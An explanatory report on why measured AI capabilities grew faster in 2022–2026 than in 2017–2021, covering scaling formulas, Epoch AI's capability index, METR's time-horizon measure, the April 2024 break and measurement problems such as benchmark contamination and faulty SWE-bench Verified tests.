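# Why AI capabilities grew at different rates in 2017–2021 and 2022–2026

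## The two periods and what an explanation must show

In 2017, the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems translated sentences, labelled photographs or played board games, and each was good at one thing. By 2026, general-purpose models wrote software, answered graduate-level science questions and solved olympiad mathematics. On several measures that researchers use, the best systems improved faster in the last few years of this period than they had before. Possible reasons include bigger training runs, better methods, better data, a new style of training that arrived in 2024, and more researchers with more money. Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from how progress is measured.

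### 2017 to 2021

In June 2017 a team at Google published the Transformer, a new design for neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. The Transformer relied more heavily than earlier designs on attention, a mechanism that helps a network pick out the parts of its input that matter most at each step. The team had translation in mind, but the design spread to nearly every other application. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the architecture behind most of today's leading general-purpose models.

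OpenAI used the Transformer to predict text. Its GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a paragraph in passable English. GPT-3 (mid-2020) had 175 billion weights and could often do a new task, such as translating a phrase or answering a trivia question, when its input included a few examples.

Many of the celebrated results of those years came from quite different systems, none of which could perform another's tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, won a blind prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020, and DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021.

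### 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use a descendant of GPT-3 through a chat window. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and handled images as well as text. OpenAI declined to publish its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Other companies also began to disclose less, so figures for the leading models since then are mostly outsiders' estimates. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. By July 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

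As of November 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near the frontier, the best level that any model has reached so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*) and its successor on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the successor as the company's new frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, the new Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it rewrote the proof so that a computer can check every step. These descriptions come from the companies' own product announcements, which are poor evidence of how fast capabilities are growing.

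The shift from many specialised systems to a few general ones complicates any comparison of the two periods. In 2020 an advance in protein prediction raised scores only in a protein contest, whereas by 2024 a single new language model could raise the best scores in mathematics, programming and chemistry on the same day. A scale built on language-model scores therefore captures much of the progress of 2022–2026 but misses a good deal of what happened in 2017–2021, which makes the earlier years look slower than they were. The difference between the periods is one of degree, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to the earlier years and specialised work continued after 2022.

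### How developers build and test a language model

Developers first pre-train a language model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and adjusting its weights until it predicts them well. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

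Post-training comes next, and shapes how the model answers, reasons and acts. Part of it trains the model to imitate good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. The score can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

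A trained model needs computation each time somebody uses it, which researchers call inference compute. Reasoning models made it far more important. Developers train them, largely by RL, to work through a problem at length, so the quality of an answer depends partly on how long the model is allowed to work. The same weights can therefore score higher next year than this year simply because the model is run with more inference compute.

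Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Any one benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and its successor o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The paper estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. This places models on one scale even if they were never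 tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies the method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Performance improves fairly regularly with training compute. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and the number of weights grow, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting the error by about the same proportion. Such regularities are called scaling laws. They describe prediction error, which doesn't directly measure skill at useful tasks, but Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own scale, where capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

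### Why pace needs its own explanation

GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2, largely because OpenAI trained it with far more compute. That doesn't explain why improvement sped up, since training compute was already growing fast in 2017–2021. Explaining the faster improvement requires finding a factor that also sped up or was absent before.

Older technologies show the same distinction. Bengio and colleagues reproduce historical comparisons from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), including computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing, which improved at an ever-increasing percentage rate between 2000 and 2020. Steady miniaturisation explains why chips were better in 2000 than in 1980. No steady process can explain the acceleration in DNA sequencing, which the OECD attributes to new sequencing methods.

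People often confuse the question of why AI capabilities grew with the question of why they grew at different rates in the two periods. Compute grew enormously in both periods, so the fact that it grew cannot by itself explain why they differ.

### A formula for the pace

Ho and colleagues relate capability to compute by the equation C = k log F + b, in which F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If one writes T for training compute and splits b into a constant and an efficiency term, b = a + k ln A, the equation becomes:

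C = a + k ln(T × A)

C is capability and A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs half the training compute (T) to reach the same capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. The product T × A is effective compute. The constant k sets how much capability rises for a given percentage increase in effective compute, and a sets the starting point.

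The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here because almost every estimate of A combines the effects of better algorithms and better training data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data may account for most of the measured gain in efficiency.

Because of the logarithm, it is the growth rates that set the pace. The gain in capability per year is:

k(gT + gA)

where gT and gA are the logarithmic growth rates of compute and efficiency. For something that grows fourfold a year, the rate is ln 4, or about 1.39. An input that grows by the same percentage every year therefore adds the same number of points every year. Compute can rise a thousandfold over five years without changing the pace at all, provided that it was rising at that rate before.

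Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that k is 6 and that training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. The yearly gain is then 6 × (1.39 + 1.10), or about 15 points. For the gain to double to 30 points with k unchanged, the sum of the two logarithms in parentheses would have to double. Doubling a logarithm means squaring the number it is taken of, so effective compute would have to grow 144x a year. If efficiency still grew 3x, training compute would have to grow 48x a year instead of 4x.

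The squaring does not depend on the value of k, which nobody knows well. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the training recipe stayed the same while compute varied. Their estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and averaged 0.168. Their scale uses different units from the invented one above, so the 0.168 cannot be compared with the 6. They also assumed that k is the same for small and large training runs, and said they lacked the data to test this. Capability is also not really a single number. Bengio and colleagues call current systems "jagged" because they do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. The formula is therefore only a rough check on whether a proposed cause is anywhere near big enough.

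It leaves five ways for the pace to change.

- An input can grow faster. This takes more than one might expect: if compute growth in the example rises from 4x to 8x a year, the yearly gain goes from 15 points to 19, an increase of 28%.
- Returns can rise, which means a higher k. The Epoch AI essay pictures this as a steeper line of capability against compute, where an ordinary efficiency gain only shifts the line sideways. In practice the two are hard to separate. When the line gets steeper while compute is growing, the result also looks like fast growth in A.
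- Capability can jump once, which means a higher a. A discovery worth 14 points, about the same as a one-off tenfold gain in efficiency, would nearly double the gain in the year it arrived. The next year the pace would be back at 15. Over a short stretch of data this is easy to mistake for a lasting acceleration.
- A new input can appear that the formula leaves out. Inference compute is the obvious candidate. If each tenfold increase in it added 7 points, and developers increased it tenfold every year, the pace would go from 15 to 22 points for as long as they kept that up.
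- The yardstick can change. Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a burst of progress in those subjects would move their scale more than an equal burst in, say, translation.

### Date, size and scope

To pass the date test, a cause must have changed when the pace changed. The Transformer fails as a direct cause, though it may well be the most important design of the decade. OpenAI was already building on it in 2019, and Ho and colleagues place the break (the date at which a fitted trend changes slope) in April 2024. Pre-training takes months, and post-training and testing take longer, so a cause can come well before the model that shows its effect, but not after it. A gradual cause should also bend the trend over several years, so a sudden change in slope would count against it.

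The size test is demanding because doubling the pace means squaring the annual growth in effective compute, from 12x to 144x. Few candidates are likely to do this alone, but none has to, because contributions add up in logarithms. A candidate that raised annual growth from 12x to about 42x would account for half of the doubling.

Researchers do not observe algorithmic efficiency, A, directly. They usually infer it from capability and training compute, attributing to A whatever compute does not explain. If capability growth speeds up while compute growth does not, measured efficiency growth must therefore speed up too. Saying that efficiency caused the acceleration then means only that something other than compute did. To explain the acceleration by efficiency, we need separate evidence, such as an experiment that compares models trained with and without a particular method.

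The scope test concerns where progress sped up. A cause should have an effect in the areas it acts on and little or none elsewhere. Larger pre-training runs should help with nearly everything a language model does, while RL with automatic checks should help most in mathematics and programming, where such checks exist. The pattern of gains might therefore distinguish the two causes even if they arrived in the same year. The test is less reliable when skills carry over between areas. A model that has learned to catch its own mistakes in algebra, for example, may also catch them in a legal argument. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether reasoning gains extend beyond mathematics and programming, and that most of the evidence so far comes from those two fields.

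## How much faster AI improved, and when the pace changed

No broad index of AI capability covers both 2017–2021 and 2022–2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark scores. For a study of long-run trends, Epoch AI loosened its rules and extended the index back to December 2021, but no further, because it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. The longest alternative is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It measures the length of tasks a model can handle and goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but includes only three models from before 2023. Researchers can therefore measure a change of pace within 2022–2026 fairly well, but they know much less about the pace in 2017–2021.

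### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Besides a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, the ECI needs a slope for each benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise as models approach its difficulty. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

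A made-up example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 1. Model Y scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it two units above that benchmark, and 50% on the hard one, which puts it level. The hard benchmark must therefore be two units harder. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 27%, which puts it one unit below. Since the benchmarks are two units apart, X and Z are equally capable.

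With real scores, the links conflict because a model may be strong at programming but weak at reading images. A computer therefore searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the results don't depend on an assumed pace of progress.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Crossing that 20-point gap takes two and a half years at 8 points a year, or 16 months at 15 points a year.

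### The April 2024 break

Epoch AI took 149 models dated December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The record score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on both, by factors of about 13 and 6 respectively. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on the Bayesian.

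That is decent support from only 17 data points, but the uncertainty is wide. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the pace could have changed anywhere between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024. Ho and colleagues had found a very similar speed-up of 1.95 times, but they used the same method and much of the same data, so their result is hardly independent confirmation. When they ran their search on artificial data that contained no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

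The pace also varied a lot around the average of 8 points a year. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for four record-setting models, and the last column shows each gain divided by the time between the two releases.

| Stretch | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 109.0 to 125.8 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 125.8 to 127.3 | 1.4 |
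| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 127.3 to 154.0 | 16.6 |

Between GLaM, a large language model from Google, and GPT-4, frontier capabilities improved nearly as fast as they did after the break. They hardly improved over the next 13 months. One could fairly describe this as fast progress that stalled after GPT-4 and then resumed, rather than slow progress that sped up.

The strength of this evidence depends on the early scores, which are poor estimates. Epoch AI's intervals for GLaM (89 to 116 points) and GPT-4 (115 to 133) overlap slightly, and it advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. It also reports that dropping the early models does not change its conclusions much, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a series that begins in 2023 has GPT-4 near its start and a "before" period that consists mostly of the stall.

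A cause that started in 2024 might explain why progress was fast from then on, but it can't explain why so little happened in the year after GPT-4. Part of the measured speed-up comes from that slow year.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR bases its measure on how long tasks take people rather than on benchmark scores. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate by someone who knows the field. The shortest tasks take a second or so and the longest more than 20 hours.

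A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the equation:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. When t equals h, the part inside the brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, so time horizons for success rates above 50% depend on it. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

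A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much sooner. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares them to what a new hire could do without knowing the project.

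Time horizons grow by multiplication, so doubling time is the natural measure of their pace. If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line, as the ECI does when progress is steady. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit).

### Doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR published doubling times for three starting dates, on both sets of tasks. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals, and the last column shows the version 1.1 doubling times as growth per year.

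| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

On version 1.1, the trend since 2024 is 2.2 times as fast as the trend since 2019. These periods overlap, because the trend since 2019 also includes all the recent models. The early years alone would probably show a doubling time longer than 197 days, which would make the contrast larger. But METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them on the new tasks. It also gave no interval for the trend since 2024.

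The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Growth since 2023 looks faster on version 1.1 mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. For example, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

Epoch AI fitted two lines to METR's older figures, as it had to the ECI, and found a smaller and later change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The same figures show the stall after GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 6.6 minutes in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes that June. OpenAI's reasoning models came next, with o1 reaching 39 minutes in December 2024 and o3 reaching 91 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes by November 2025.

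In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That barely changes the pace, because a 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling. On version 1.1, the horizon doubled more than six times in two years, from 3.6 minutes for a GPT-4 model of November 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

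A larger problem is that METR's tasks are now almost too short to measure the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon is about 12 hours, and none of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The version 1.1 series therefore cannot show whether the pace changed again during 2026.

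METR has since extended its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judged that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast but are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show only how well models perform now. Models could still be improving quickly at these tasks, but measuring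 the pace would require earlier scores on the same tasks.

Even where the data are good, a doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Four measures and eight curves

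The two-line fits have a weakness in common, which is that they assume one sudden bend. Progress might instead have accelerated gradually all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April of that year, compared more possibilities on four measures:

- the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in FrontierMath, two other sets of competition-style problems and the results of a project called MathArena
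- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which the model has to write working code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The first three were a straight line, which means a constant pace, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five accelerated smoothly, and ranged from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

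A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the following months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. The main test of accuracy, which it had chosen beforehand, was the error six months ahead. To see whether a curve ranked first by luck, it also removed single models or short blocks of data and checked whether the ranking changed.

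It repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, either holding it flat between records or joining the records with straight lines. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

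Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three measures, using one line for reasoning models and another for other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study does not establish an exact growth rate or rule out a gradual acceleration.

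This is better evidence of a speed-up than the earlier fit, because it rests on predictions and on more than one measure. It is less useful for identifying the cause. Epoch AI specified which models were reasoning models for the best-performing fit, but not for the others. It also notes that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of RL and more inference compute.

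WeirdML V2 was the exception, with no sign of acceleration and scores that a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the test is unusual. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL training on such a setting. If so, the speed-up does not extend to all programming, since WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic scoring. But the index has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change of pace.

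The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be smaller for work whose correctness is harder to check.

### Progress in 2017–2021

For the earlier period, the record consists mostly of separate benchmarks, each of which researchers used for a few years.

Language models quickly overtook the human reference scores. GLUE, a collection of nine tests of language understanding, appeared in spring 2018, when the best systems averaged about 70 points. Google's BERT, an early Transformer model, reached about 80 that October, and other models passed the human reference score of 87 in mid-2019. Researchers had already released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019, with a best score of about 71 and a human reference score of just under 90. Models from Microsoft and Google passed that human score around the start of 2021, some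 20 months after the test's release.

These results didn't mean that models understood language as well as people do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat the human score on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

Image recognition improved fastest before 2017. On ImageNet, where a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the usual estimate of human error is about 5% when any of five guesses can be correct. The best systems were below that by 2015 and had reached about 2% by 2017, the last year of the annual contest. After that, little error was left to remove, and many of the remaining mistakes came from photographs with doubtful labels.

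Results from different games can't be combined into a yearly rate of improvement because they have no common scale. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best Go players in 2016 and 2017, researchers moved on to other games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, and in 2020 its Agent57 beat a human reference score on all 57 games in a standard set of Atari video games.

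Protein structure prediction comes closest to having a continuous record, because a blind contest tests it every two years. The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a prediction matches the protein's real shape. In the hardest category, the best entry's typical score rose from about 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems produced both gains.

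In this one field, progress was fastest in the earlier period, partly because a score of 87 leaves no room for another gain of the same size. Neither this pattern nor the one on ImageNet shows that AI progress slowed in general after 2021.

How long a benchmark lasts is an unreliable way to compare the periods, because it depends partly on how hard the designers made the test. GLUE lasted a little over a year and SuperGLUE less than two, which is short even by recent standards. But models started within 17 points of the human score on GLUE, and a test on which they start near zero may last longer even if they are improving faster.

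Only METR's time horizon puts models from both periods on one scale, and its early figures are uncertain. GPT-2's estimated horizon is about 2.4 seconds and GPT-3's is 9 seconds. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November. The doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is eight months if counted from February, but three and a half months if counted from November, which is about as fast as the trend since 2024. The two models' confidence intervals also overlap, so their estimates can't establish either doubling time.

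The longer stretch from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023 is more informative. The horizon grew from 9 seconds to between 3.5 and 5.4 minutes, depending on the set of tasks. It therefore doubled every 6.5 to 7.5 months, about half the pace of the trend since 2024. No general measure shows faster progress in 2017–2021 than in the last few years, but the evidence that progress was slower is thin because there are so few models.

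### Dating the change

There is no good evidence that the pace changed at the end of 2021. The extended ECI starts then, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after. METR's series includes models from before and after that date, and METR found that steady exponential growth fit its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than the linear and hyperbolic curves it tried. With only three early models in the series, a modest change could be missed, but a very large one would probably be visible. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased the number of people using language models, but that increase doesn't measure how fast the models were improving.

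The evidence for 2024 is much stronger, though the exact month is uncertain. Epoch AI's fits put the bend in April on the ECI and in October on the time horizon. The first reasoning model, a preview of o1, came out on 12 September, a few weeks after the end of the 90% interval for the ECI's bend. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the fit uses two lines that must meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, as the April 2026 study suggests, the best-fitting bend can fall before they appeared.

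Some of the early improvement was real, however. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, scores 132.3 on the ECI, five points above the previous month's record. In June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's time horizon. Neither is a reasoning model, so reasoning models cannot have caused these gains. The gains may mark the end of the stall after GPT-4 more than the start of a new trend.

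AI progress may have sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate covers only Anthropic's models, including some it has not released.

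## Whether measurement creates the apparent speed-up

Scores can start rising faster even if AI systems don't start improving faster. Researchers might have misjudged the early models, chosen tests that overstate the abilities of recent ones, or used scales on which the same improvement adds more points near the top. But most measurement errors don't create a false speed-up. An index that scores every model five points too high still gives the right pace, because the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. An error can create a false speed-up only if it grows or shrinks over time, and it can explain the break only if it does so around 2024.

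### Thin early data

A model normally enters the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Few models from before 2023 qualify, because they have results on fewer benchmarks and would score close to zero on many newer ones.

With so few models, one poor estimate, such as GLaM's, can greatly change the measured speed-up. Epoch AI's central estimate for GLaM is 109 points. Measured from there, the record rose 7.9 points a year up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, less than half the later pace of 16.6. If GLaM's score were 89, the bottom of its interval, the earlier pace would be 16.4 and the speed-up would almost vanish. If it were 116, the top, the earlier pace would be 4.8 and the later pace would be more than three times as fast.

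An error in GLaM's score alone could not erase the speed-up. DeepMind's Gopher, from the same month, scores 104, so it would become the record holder and the earlier pace would be about 10 points a year. The speed-up would disappear only if several early scores were too high together. That is possible because the early models were tested on many of the same old benchmarks, so a mistake in linking those benchmarks to newer ones would shift all the early scores.

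The starting date matters even more. The table compares the pace up to April 2024 with the later pace of 16.6 points a year. It uses only the first and last score of each period, which is cruder than fitting a line.

| First model in the series | Score | Points per year to April 2024 | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM (December 2021) | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
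| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

A later start gives more weight to the stall after GPT-4. This also affects a newer Epoch AI analysis, which uses data from September 2026 and excludes models from before 2023. In that analysis, record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and earlier record-setters without reasoning improved by 6. The slower trend starts with GPT-4. Starting it with GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later, gives about 11 points a year from the same scores, so most of the difference between 6 and 14 comes from the stall. A smaller difference in slope remains, along with a jump in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7, which was 7.5 points above the best model without reasoning at the time.

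The time horizon has a similar gap. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, no model set a record in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, doesn't easily solve the problem, because the company labels many older scores as estimates without making clear where they come from. YafahEdelman, an Epoch AI researcher, objected to a forum post that based the early part of its trend lines on these estimates.

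Leaving out the early data makes the speed-up larger, so errors in those data can't be the whole explanation for it. The early data are a good reason to distrust any exact figure for the size of the speed-up, but not to doubt that scores rose faster after April 2024 than in the year before.

### Choice of tasks

The ECI and the time horizon both lean towards programming and mathematics, but a constant bias of this kind can't by itself make progress appear to speed up. An index weighted towards mathematics speeds up only if systems start improving faster at mathematics, or if its newer benchmarks are more mathematical than its older ones. More likely, the speed-up is real but covers a narrower range of skills than the word "capability" suggests.

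To check how far its results depend on tidy tasks, METR rated its longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", or how much they resemble untidy real work. Second Thoughts points out that the average was only 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The trend was fairly similar for the tidier and messier tasks, but this is weak evidence about work messier than any of them.

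A narrow speed-up would leave progress in other fields at its old pace. Testing that requires a measure that covers other fields and goes back well before 2024, and hardly any exist. The Remote Labor Index covers the right kind of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and graphic design. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Later scores were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

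These results count against the idea that models improve only where a computer can mark the answers. But the index began after the break, so it can't show whether progress sped up. The Center for AI Safety also ran the newer models with better supporting software, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This suggests the ECI overstates how useful the models are, but it could do so whether or not progress was speeding up.

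### Contamination and training towards a test

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark by choosing data and exercises that resemble the test. This does teach the model a skill, but its score exaggerates how well it will do on other work.

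SWE-bench Verified also suffered from contamination and faulty marking. OpenAI selected its 500 programming problems in 2024 from a larger set published in 2023, with three experts checking each candidate. Each problem comes from a public software project whose developers had already fixed it. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests.

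In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked into the reasons. It took 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

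- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, so the slow gains near 80% may reflect the limits of the test.

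Contamination had the opposite effect, raising scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from a later version of the software. The 31 problems make up 6% of the benchmark, and the record score had risen by the same amount in the previous six months.

To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions word for word, in one case from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

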